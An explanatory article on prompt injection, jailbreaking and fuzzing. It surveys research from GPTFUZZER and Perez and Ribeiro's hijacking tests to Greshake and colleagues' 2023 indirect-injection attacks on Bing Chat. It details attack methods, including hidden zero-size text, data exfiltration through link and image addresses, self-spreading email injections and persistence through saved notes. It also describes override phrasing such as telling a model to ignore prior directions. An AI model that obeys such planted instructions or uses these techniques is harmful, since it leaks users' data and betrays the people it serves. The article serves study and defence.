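# Prompt injection and the use of fuzzing to find prompts that break language models

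## What prompt injection, jailbreaking and fuzzing are

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it is given. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them instead of doing its intended task. Jailbreaking is a related attack that uses a prompt, called a jailbreak, to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Fuzzing is an older technique from software testing, in which a tester runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and keeps those that cause failures. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to jailbreaking with a system that writes jailbreaks automatically, and later researchers applied the same kind of search to prompt injection. Throughout this work, the target model is the language model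 being attacked or tested.

### One sequence of tokens

People usually use a language model through an application. The developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes before the user's input. The application then adds the user's request and any outside text the job needs, such as a web page or an email. If the application also lets the model use tools such as email, a browser or a code runner, the model is an agent, and the output of each tool is also added to the input.

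Suppose a newspaper uses a model to sort readers' comments into polite and rude. The developer explains the two labels in the system prompt and tells the model to answer with one of them. A reader submits a comment that insults a columnist and ends with an instruction to label the comment polite. The application pastes the comment beneath the system prompt. A tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model uses these numbers to calculate which token is likely to come next. If the reader's instruction affects the calculation more than the developer's instructions do, the model answers "polite", and the reader has carried out a prompt injection.

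This happened without any malfunction. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts by the developer who popularised the attack's name in 2022, describes the input as literally a list of integers that does not distinguish instructions from user text. Developers can put markers, or delimiters, around the comment and tell the model that everything between them is material to sort, but Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, calls this obvious fix "very easily defeated". An attacker can type the same markers. An application can strip those out, but Willison also got a model to abandon a summary and write a poem about a panda with text that contained no markers.

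The problem starts in the model's first layer, which turns each token number into a vector, called an embedding, that all later layers work from. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has only one embedding per token, so "polite" in the newspaper's system prompt and "polite" in the insulting comment start out as the same vector. The model must work out from context which one belongs to a command. In an earlier study with the same lead author, researchers tested how well models do this. They put an unrelated instruction in the part of the input meant for commands, then in the part meant for data, and compared the outputs. A model that keeps commands and data apart carries out the instruction only when it appears in the command part. None of the models they tested did so reliably.

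Providers of chat models wrap each stretch of text in role tags, special tokens that label it as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train their models to rank these sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order of privilege as system prompt, user, earlier conversation, tool output. Willison (2025) quoted a passage in October of that year claiming that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", which is too strong if taken literally, since role tags do mark them. But a role tag is itself a token, and whether it has any effect depends on what the model learned in training.

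Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained small classifiers to tell from that activity which tag a token was under. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied them to a short conversation about gardening, which included the private reasoning that many current models write before they answer. With correct tags, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all tags removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability that those passages were user text was 2%, which shows that the classifications here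 depended on how the text sounded rather than how it was tagged.

That conversation was a case study on one open-weight model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation does not show that confusion about roles is the whole cause, but it fits the claim in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) that a model can internally give a low-priority request more weight than the system prompt that should overrule it.

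Even perfect tags would leave a difficulty. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* argues that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. The same email can be plain content in one context and carry a directive in another. The newspaper's classifier should treat a request to label a comment polite as text to classify, but an assistant whose user has asked it to deal with the editor's latest email should probably act on the same request if it appears there. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by training models to ignore every command in outside text, since much useful work requires following some of them.

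### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that exploits SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. Willison chose the term because an application built on a language model also joins untrusted text to trusted text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of injection attack and gives much the same root cause for each, a failure to separate the system's instructions from its input.

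SQL injection, however, can be prevented with parameterised queries, in which the developer fixes the command in advance and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value. The database engine never interprets that value as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison fails because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query will therefore wait for a fix that may never come, and will meanwhile build systems that are unsafe without it. David C would rather class prompt injection with "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider induces a privileged program to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and calls a language model an "inherently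 confusable" deputy.

*ASIDE* attempts to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. The modified model gives a token the embedding *e* when it belongs to an instruction and *Re* when it belongs to data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. The application must know beforehand which text is which, as an email program does. After ordinary training with no safety examples, the modified models scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than standard ones on the test of separating instructions from data. On one benchmark of indirect injection (attacks planted in text that the model processes), the average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

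Marking data as data inside a language model therefore helps, but it protects less well than a parameterised query. The database engine cannot execute the value in the gap, whereas the modified model has only learned to follow planted instructions less often, and more than a quarter of the attacks on that benchmark still worked. I think David C's pessimism is still justified after the experiment in a slightly altered form, because language models lack a way to enforce the label on data more than they lack the label itself.

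Prompt injection and SQL injection also differ in their consequences. Brodt and colleagues note that SQL injection has a deterministic outcome, while prompt injection does not. This matters when testing a model, because an injection that failed once may succeed on the next attempt. They also note that an injected prompt can reach everything the application has permission to access, while the damage from SQL injection stays within the database. This second contrast is slightly overstated, since according to David C, SQL injection has sometimes let attackers run code as the database server.

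### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024) complained about people who keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that depends on joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety measures within the model itself. The newspaper's commenter overrides the developer's task but asks for nothing forbidden, since "polite" is an acceptable answer. Someone who coaxes a bare model into giving instructions for a weapon overrides its safety training, which can happen without any application or developer's task.

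Direct and indirect injection also have different victims. In direct injection the attacker types the input, as when the user of a translation app tells it to talk like a pirate, and the developer loses control of the app. In indirect injection the instructions are in content that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is a user who may only have asked for a summary. The newspaper comment falls between the two, since the attacker types it but the model reads it for the newspaper. Willison considers injection a much more serious problem than jailbreaking, because its damage grows with what the application can do, while the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot. His judgement about jailbreaks dates from 2024, when models contained less information worth extracting.

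Researchers still disagree about how prompt injection and jailbreaking are related. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) lists jailbreaking as one technique of prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps of a single attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input and jailbreaking gets past any refusal that follows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) puts both under "instruction hijacking" and separates them partly by attacker. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in an injection the attacker may be the user or a third party. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how an exchange on X among several specialists changed its author's mind about the distinction.

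People confuse prompt injection and jailbreaking partly because the two overlap. Many chat products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules has both injected a prompt and jailbroken the product.

GPTFUZZER is a jailbreaking tool. It produces jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a gap for any forbidden question. Yu and colleagues use "jailbreak prompt" only for a template with a question already inserted. Templates are useful because one that works for one question may work for hundreds of others.

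A program can nonetheless search for both attacks in much the same way, though it needs a different test of success for each. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) observes that injections and jailbreaks can both count as failures of the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of sources described above, when they lead a model to act against higher-priority instructions. In both cases, the tester is looking for inputs that make the model follow the lower-priority text instead.

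### Fuzzing

Yu and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with proposing fuzzing in 1990 as a way to find bugs by feeding a program random or nearly random inputs. Yu and colleagues group later methods by how much the tester knows about the program. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs, a grey-box fuzzer works with partial knowledge of its internals, and a white-box fuzzer analyses the source code to build inputs that probe particular weaknesses. A black-box tester of a language model sees neither its weights (the numbers it learned in training) nor its code. Anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet is in this position.

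A tester who wants to find bugs in a program that displays pictures might begin with a few ordinary picture files. These files are seeds, the inputs from which the fuzzer makes variants. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it by changing some of its bytes at random, and opens the altered file in the program. Most altered files display normally or produce an error message, and the fuzzer discards them. If one crashes the program, the tester has found a bug. The fuzzer then picks another seed and repeats the cycle, often for a very long time.

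AFL, the fuzzer that inspired GPTFUZZER, also keeps inputs that crash nothing. It tracks code coverage, which is the parts of the program's code that an input causes to run, and favours seeds that seem likely to bring out new behaviour. If an altered picture sends the program down a path no earlier file had reached, AFL adds it to the pool of seeds. This lets the search build on earlier progress. A bug may lie behind several checks, and a random change will hardly ever pass all of them at once, but a file that passes the first check becomes the starting point for files that might pass the second. Other researchers have since studied seed choice as a separate problem, using methods from the study of gambling machines and from game-playing programs to choose the next seed.

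This procedure relies on crashes and code coverage, and neither is useful for testing a language model. The model returns fluent text rather than crashing, whether an attack succeeds or fails, so a tester can distinguish the two only by what the text means. Code coverage reveals almost nothing because a model performs broadly the same series of arithmetic operations on any input, and its behaviour lies in billions of learned numbers. A black-box tester also cannot see which lines of code ran.

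Fuzzers for language models use a judge, rather than a crash, to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The judge is a program or model, and papers also call it the oracle or the judgment model. For some injections it can be very simple. Watson and colleagues planted instructions in material for industrial documents such as safety data sheets, and each successful attack left a known trace that a short program could search for in the output. Jailbreaks seldom leave such a trace, so the judge has to distinguish replies that answer a forbidden question from replies that merely discuss it. It can be wrong, whereas a software crash is hard to mistake for anything else. If the judge mistakes a polite evasion for an answer, it adds a useless template to the seeds, and the fuzzer goes on to make variants of that template.

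Coverage is harder to replace. GPTFUZZER keeps a new template only if the judge classifies it as successful, so the search cannot build on templates that nearly worked. Good starting seeds therefore matter more, and GPTFUZZER begins with jailbreaks that people had already written.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test questions, on which it succeeds. Watson and colleagues ran 3,000 injection trials and counted 1,953 successes, an ASR of 65.1%. The rate varied widely by model, from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Instructions added to the prompt itself succeeded in 73.2% of trials, and instructions hidden in a source document succeeded in 57.0%.

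Jailbreak templates need a finer measure because a fuzzer produces many of them and an attacker may try more than one. Top-1 ASR is the share of questions on which the best template succeeds, and top-5 ASR is the share on which at least one of the best five succeeds. If the best template gets answers to 60 of 100 forbidden questions, and the next four together get answers to 25 of the remaining 40, the top-1 ASR is 60% and the top-5 ASR is 85%. For the same questions and replies, top-5 ASR is always at least as high as top-1 ASR, so a comparison between attacks means little unless both report the same measure.

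## The first experiments on overriding an application's instructions

### How the attack got its name

Several people noticed prompt injection in 2022, after developers had begun building products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Preamble, an AI security company, told OpenAI about it privately on 3 May. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the first email concerned classification tasks and OpenAI acknowledged it within 30 minutes, but Preamble did not publish the exchange until 22 September. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, describes a small test by Preamble's researchers. The test used 40 examples for each of four models and told the model to give an item a label chosen by the attacker. All four models were susceptible, but three were BERT and two of its relatives,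 which do not follow instructions the way GPT-3 does, so the attacker's label may have changed their output simply by appearing in the text.

On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether anyone could do "the equivalent of sql injection" to services that wrap GPT-3, and called the idea a prompt-injection attack. Willison (2025) credits this post with coining the term, four months before Willison used it.

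The attack became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted several examples on Twitter. AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), an archived copy of a blog post by Willison, quotes Goodside describing them as inputs "that order the model to ignore its previous directions". In the first example, GPT-3 had instructions to translate a text from English to French. The text was itself an instruction to output a joke phrase instead of translating, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the original instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must carry on translating, but GPT-3 gave the same reply.

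In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security exploit and not just an academic trick, because developers were already building software that joined users' text to a fixed prompt. He hoped OpenAI would offer separate slots for instructions and data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had them, and that injections in the data slot still worked.

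On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. Users soon made it threaten the president and accuse a senator of being a serial killer. One user got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

The next day Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, explained why the attack was worrying to a security engineer. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove that an untested prompt will fail, and a protection that stops 99% of attacks only delays an attacker until they find one of the remaining 1%. A new version of the model may also respond differently to the same prompt, so the developer has to retest after every upgrade. Automated search can reduce the work of retesting, but it can't prove that every attack will fail.

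### Perez and Ribeiro's tests on GPT-3

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro published success rates for attacks of this kind in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. The attacker's aim was either goal hijacking (making the model print a chosen string instead of doing its job) or prompt leaking (making it print the application's instructions, which today would usually be in the system prompt). Perez and Ribeiro tested the attacks on 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page, such as one for correcting grammar. These were samples for developers to copy, not live products, so the results don't reflect any filtering a company might have added.

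Their program, PromptInject, builds each attack from interchangeable parts, so a tester can change one while keeping the others fixed. Success in goal hijacking is easy to check because the attack tries to make the model output a specific string. The security scanner garak now includes PromptInject, and its documentation describes a detector that looks for that exact string. This check leaves little room for the kind of errors possible when judging jailbreaks, but it measures only whether the attacker controlled the output, not whether harm followed.

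With their main settings, Perez and Ribeiro hijacked text-davinci-002, the most capable model they tested, in 58.6% of attempts. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference:

- Replacing one verb in the attacker's instruction with a near synonym moved the rate from 35.7% to 43.6%.
- A row of separator characters raised it from 43.6% to 58.6% at ten characters, with no further gain at 20.
- The rate was 70.0% when the string to print was harmless, 58.6% when it was hostile and 49.3% when it called for violence.

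Others also saw this sensitivity to wording at the time. *Exploring prompt injection attacks*, an account of Goodside's example by the security firm NCC Group, warns that not every sentence that makes sense to a person works on the model. A few failed attempts were therefore weak evidence that an application was safe. The differences between the strings suggest that the model somewhat resisted producing violent text even after it had abandoned its task. An attacker who wants forbidden output has to overcome that resistance too, which is the overlap between injection and jailbreaking described earlier. But Perez and Ribeiro report only one or two strings of each type, too few to separate the effect of harmfulness from that of the wording.

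Prompt leaking was harder. A plain request to print the instructions succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, and presenting the request as a proofreading job raised that to 23.6%. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* describes another experiment where five handwritten prompts leaked the instructions more than 60% of the time on every model and dataset, so the lower figures probably reflect how those requests were worded rather than a limit on the attack.

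People disagreed about how much a leaked prompt matters. Willison thought that a carefully written prompt could be valuable intellectual property. Goodside, in a comment on the forum Hacker News, advised startups not to worry about leaks, since web developers already accept that anyone can view a page's source code. This advice is sound for a product whose value doesn't depend on keeping its prompt secret, but less sound if the prompt contains safety rules, because a user who has read the rules knows what to get around.

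Perez and Ribeiro's most quoted finding is that more capable models were easier to hijack. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the attack success rates were 13.8% for Ada, 29.5% for Babbage, 23.8% for Curie, and 30.5% and 58.6% for the first and second versions of Davinci. The rates did not rise steadily with size. Babbage was more vulnerable than the larger Curie and almost as vulnerable as the first Davinci. The largest increase was between the two versions of Davinci, which suggests that the cause was how OpenAI trained the later one.

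*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) reports experiments done in the same year as Perez and Ribeiro's, on the same two goals. *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (Sandoval, 2026) gives their average success rate as about 31% on undefended GPT-3 models. Injections succeeded more often on Davinci than on the smaller versions, and much more often than on the older GPT-2. Sandoval's explanation is that an injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which is also what makes the model useful. The two studies may have shared most of their materials, since the second team's code repository is also called PromptInject and the mean of Perez and Ribeiro's five rates is also 31%. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if the studies were clearly independent.

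### A definition that covers any task

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) complained that most existing work consisted of case studies, and they proposed a definition that covers attacks with any goal, not just printing a fixed string. They treat a task as an instruction together with some data. A prompt injection attack modifies the data of the user's target task so that the application does the attacker's injected task instead.

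To illustrate the notation, suppose a prankster wants the newspaper's comment classifier to answer a question about the weather.

| Symbol | Meaning | Newspaper example |
|---|---|---|
| *s*ᵗ | Target instruction | Label the comment polite or rude |
| *x*ᵗ | Target data | A comment insulting a columnist |
| *s*ᵉ | Injected instruction | Say whether a sentence is about sport or weather |
| *x*ᵉ | Injected data | "It rained all morning." |
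| *y*ᵉ | Correct answer to the injected task | "Weather" |

Let *f* be the language model and let ⊕ mean joining two texts end to end. Without an attack the application returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ), which should be "rude". The attack is a function *A* that turns the comment and the injected task into compromised data:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

The application now returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*). The attack has worked if the answer is "weather" and failed if it is still "rude". The attacker can change only the data, so the developer's instruction *s*ᵗ stays the same.

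Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows neither the wording of that instruction nor which model the application uses, and may have no chance to test the attack beforehand. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, for example, usually cannot try it on the employer's screening software first. Perez and Ribeiro's attacker is a user of the application and can keep trying. Fuzzing requires many attempts, so an attacker who cannot make them on the application itself needs a stand-in.

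The attacks that Liu and colleagues compared differ only in what *A* adds around the injected task. Their naive attack adds nothing, so *x̃* = *x*ᵗ ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ. "Escape characters" inserts a special character, such as a line break, to suggest a change of context. "Context ignoring" adds an instruction to disregard the preceding text, as Goodside's examples did. "Fake completion" inserts a false answer to the target task, so that the model treats that task as finished and moves on. The tweet by @himbodhisattva had already contained this last idea, and Willison used it in 2023 to get past delimiters without typing any. Liu and colleagues' own contribution, the combined attack, combines all these additions.

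### How the benchmark scores an attack

An attack can succeed completely and still produce a wrong answer, because the model may be bad at the injected task. Liu and colleagues therefore use more than one measure. Performance under no attacks (PNA-I, when they apply it to the injected task) is the model's score when someone simply asks it to do that task. Attack success value (ASV) is its average score on the injected task when the task arrives through an attack:

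ASV = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*), *y*ᵉ]

Here *M* is the scoring rule. For classification it gives 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. Matching rate (MR) replaces the correct answer with whatever the model says when asked directly:

MR = average of *M*[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*), *f*(*s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ)]

Suppose the prankster submits 100 comments, each with a different sentence about sport or weather, and the attack works in 80 of them. Suppose also that the classifier labels 90% of such sentences correctly and makes the same mistakes whether the question comes directly or through the attack. The PNA-I is then 0.90, the ASV is 0.72 and the MR is 0.80. Only the MR equals the share of comments that hijacked the model.

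ASV is therefore not the same as the attack success rate used elsewhere in this field, and the two differ most for tasks without a single right answer. Liu and colleagues score summaries and grammar corrections by their overlap with a reference text, which even a good answer seldom matches closely. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on summaries when asked directly. Under the combined attack, its ASV for summaries was between 0.38 and 0.42, which makes the attack look weak, but its MR was between 0.76 and 0.83. Liu and colleagues call PNA-I an upper bound on ASV, but their results exceed it slightly in places, as when GPT-4 scored 0.94 on sentiment analysis directly and 0.97 under attack.

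### What the benchmark found

The benchmark has seven tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, detecting hateful posts, detecting spam, correcting grammar, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and summarising. Each serves as both a target task and an injected task, which gives 49 pairs. Liu and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of target and injected data for each pair and tested ten models. When both tasks were of the same type, they chose examples with different correct labels, because an answer of "not spam" could otherwise have come from either task.

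On GPT-4, the average ASV was 0.62 for the naive attack, 0.65 for context ignoring, 0.66 for escape characters, 0.70 for fake completion and about 0.75 for the combined attack. The naive attack, which only adds a second task to the data, scored more than four-fifths as high as the combined attack, so the tricks in the other attacks account for only a small part of the weakness. The attacks reached these scores even though role tags marked the instruction as the system message and the data as the user message.

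Across all ten models, the combined attack averaged an ASV of 0.62 and an MR of 0.78. The application's intended task made little difference to the results. The injected task mattered more. MR was 0.90 for sentiment analysis and 0.67 for summarisation, perhaps because easier tasks are easier to inject. Adding worked examples of the application's task to the developer's prompt barely changed the results. Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences and judged none of them sufficient.

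Larger models were again more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and ASV, but this evidence is weak. With only ten models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in 20. The size used for GPT-4, the most vulnerable model, was also more than four times that of any other model, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's actual size.

### How later work changed the picture

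Both sets of scores are for models that are now several generations old. More capable models have not always proved more vulnerable, although Sandoval still maintained in 2026 that capability and vulnerability "move together". In Watson and colleagues' trials, injections succeeded far more often against a small open-weight model than against a much more capable Claude Sonnet model. A model that follows instructions better is easier to hijack unless it has been trained to recognize whose instructions to follow, and providers have since added that training.

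Developers have also used the early attacks to train defences, with mixed results. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that models trained on such overt examples learn to react to the words and positions typical of attacks, and refuse harmless requests that share them. A model that resists the 2022 attacks may therefore only be recognising their wording.

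Liu and colleagues' framework has lasted better than their numbers. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework's distinction between a target task and an injected task to models that read images. The attacker alters only the image, not the user's text. Models whose internals the attacker could not see carried out the injected task in 66.36% of cases.

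*AlignSentinel* (2026) still uses the benchmark but, unlike the original definition, separates instructions in the input that conflict with the developer's from those that agree with them. For example, if the developer tells a coding assistant to avoid endless loops, a request that repeats this instruction is harmless, but one that permits such loops conflicts with it. A detector that flags every instruction would block both requests.

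People devised every attack in the 2023 benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suggested automatic optimisation for future research. Sandoval gives more weight to attackers' move from direct to indirect injection.

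## Instructions hidden in web pages: the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat

In Perez and Ribeiro's experiments, the attacker was a user of the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text that the model reads while handling another person's request, without typing anything to the model directly. Willison credits Greshake's team with the term.

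The attacker can use whatever the application can do for its user, from searching the web to sending email, and one planted page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. But the attacker cannot see the conversation or rephrase an instruction that fails, so the planted text has to work whatever the user asks. An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a way to receive it.

Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, was an obvious target because its input routinely included text written by strangers. It ran on GPT-4 and answered questions by searching the web and adding what it found to the model's input.

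### How the instructions arrive and what harm they do

The four classes of delivery that Greshake and colleagues describe include passive, active and user-driven delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker places the text where an application will retrieve it, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for instance in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. In user-driven delivery, the victim unknowingly gives it to the model by copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into ChatGPT without noticing the instructions in it. Watson and colleagues give a benign example, in which a teacher puts odd instructions in white text in an assignment to catch students who give it to a chatbot. The victim enters the text in these cases, but the injection is still indirect because someone else wrote the instructions.

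In the last class, hidden injection, the attacker can conceal the prompt by encoding it, putting it in an image, or giving the model a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The injected text still has to reach the model by one of the other routes.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the harms by the attacker's aim so that the list would still apply when techniques changed. They demonstrated each harm on Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, or on mock applications they built.

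| Harm | Attacker's aim | Example they demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Obtain private data | Bing Chat tried to find out the user's real name |
| Fraud | Obtain money or passwords | Bing Chat announced a fake gift card |
| Malware | Spread harmful software or the injection itself | A mock email assistant sent the injection to every contact |
| Intrusion | Gain lasting control of the model or system | A mock assistant fetched new orders before each task |
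| Manipulated content | Distort what the user reads | Bing Chat denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | Make the assistant slow or useless | Bing Chat timed out without answering |

### One attack on Bing Chat, step by step

The easiest attack to follow is one that Greshake put on a public demonstration page. Willison linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* on 1 March 2023.

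The attack began with ordinary text on a web page, set in font size zero so that visitors could not see it. A user opened the page in Edge, Microsoft's browser, which had an optional sidebar where Bing Chat could read the page on display. Greshake told Vice (*Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*) that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began, though Microsoft had not explained how it chose that content. The hidden text therefore entered the model's input with the user's first message, even if the user did not ask about the page.

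The passage claimed that a different assistant had taken over, one with a pirate accent and a secret aim of learning the user's name. Bing Chat adopted the role, apologised in pirate dialect for the regular chatbot's absence, and tried to get the user's name. The last step was to put the name into the address of a link and recommend that link, so that a click would send the name to the attacker's server. The attack didn't need the accent, which was there only to make the takeover visible. According to Greshake, the injection stayed active until the user had both cleared the conversation and closed the page.

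In another session, one of the researchers played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. After the user shared an article about a movement, Bing Chat addressed them by the name they had given and pressed them to follow a link to an exclusive website about the movement. The planted text had told it to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but had not suggested any of these topics or tactics, so an attacker does not need to see or script the conversation if the model can improvise.

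This shows how the model behaved but not how real victims would respond, since the "journalist" knew what was going on. Greshake and colleagues note that the chatbot sometimes pushed its links blatantly or gave answers that few people would believe.

The user also had to click the link, but another attack on Bing Chat required no click. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how a malicious comment or advertisement on a page could make the chatbot display an image whose address contained the user's data. The browser would send out that data when it loaded the image.

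Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that it was taking action. According to Greshake's page, Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where the demonstration was. This disabled the demonstration, but an attacker could use another host or leave a comment on someone else's site.

### Corrupting the search itself

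Bing Chat had a filter against malicious prompts, but it apparently covered only direct injection. The filter ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but when the jailbreak came from a web page, the model followed it. If the resulting answer clearly broke the rules, the application deleted it partway through, but the model stayed in its new role for the next question.

Some of the attacks spoiled the work the user had asked for rather than giving the model a side task. In one, the planted text told Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times* as a source. Bing Chat then ran searches to justify the ban. In one session, it cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge as evidence that the paper had lost its credibility, though the removal had nothing to do with credibility. In another test, planted text described a person with conservative or liberal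 views and told the model to agree with that person. The model's answers leaned toward the person's politics even on topics that the text had never mentioned.

When the attack made Bing Chat deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the chatbot also misreported an article it had found. Greshake and colleagues compared this with an unmodified Bing Chat, which summarised the article correctly. They could not tell whether the planted text had caused the error directly or whether the model was by then keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones.

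Attacks on availability were less reliable. Telling the chatbot to do a long task before each reply often made it time out. Telling it not to search often worked, "although not consistently". A subtler attack replaced the letters of each search query with lookalike characters. The query looked normal to the user but returned useless results, and Bing Chat sometimes made up an answer to the original question while citing the irrelevant pages.

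### Code completion and mock applications

GitHub Copilot suggests the next lines of a program as a developer types. It adds snippets from recently opened files to the model's input. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a comment inside a software package, where they would have no effect when the program ran and automated tests would not detect them. If the developer opened the package in an editor, the comment could influence Copilot's later suggestions.

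This was the weakest result in the paper. The injection worked in small examples but was "very sensitive to context", and it lost much of its effect inside larger applications, where the snippet was probably a smaller part of the prompt. Copilot's method of choosing snippets was also secret. Anyone who can get a developer to install a package can already run code on the developer's machine, so the attack adds less here than in a chatbot.

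The team built a mock assistant to study harms that needed tools Bing Chat lacked, using GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. The assistant could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. All the tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and none acted on a real system.

In the email test, the user asked the assistant to check for new messages. One contained an instruction to send the same message to every contact. The assistant looked up the contacts, sent the copies and reported that it had followed the instructions. If the recipients' assistants did the same, the message would spread like a computer worm, although it contained no program code. In the remote-control test, the assistant fetched an instruction from the attacker's server before summarising a page about birds, and wrote the summary in a pirate accent. In the persistence test, it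 saved an injected instruction in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, when the note took effect again.

The team also hid a short instruction in a copy of Wikipedia's article on Einstein. The instruction made the assistant search for a keyword, and the search returned a second, longer instruction. The attacker therefore had to hide only about a sentence in the page that a person might inspect.

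The mock assistant made the attacker's job easier by passing the email and other tool results to GPT-4 under the system tag, as its published transcripts show. Providers now give tool output a low-ranked tag. The developer's instructions told the model to avoid prompt injections, but the injections arrived with the same authority as that warning. The tests still show what happens once a model accepts an injected instruction, but they are a poor guide to how readily it would accept one from a correctly labelled email.

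### What the demonstrations could establish

Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. A rate would have depended on what each user asked first, whether the manipulation lasted through follow-up questions, and how convincing people found it. They left these factors to later work. They say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they kept the original spelling mistakes to show how little skill the attack required. That suggests a high success rate, but it can't be calculated without a count of failures.

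They also avoided planting anything where the public might retrieve it. The Bing Chat tests used the sidebar and local files, so they did not show whether text would reach the model intact through a search index. An anecdote in an April 2023 post by Willison suggests that it could. The academic Mark Riedl had added a line to a profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was an expert in time travel. Bing did so when people asked about Riedl.

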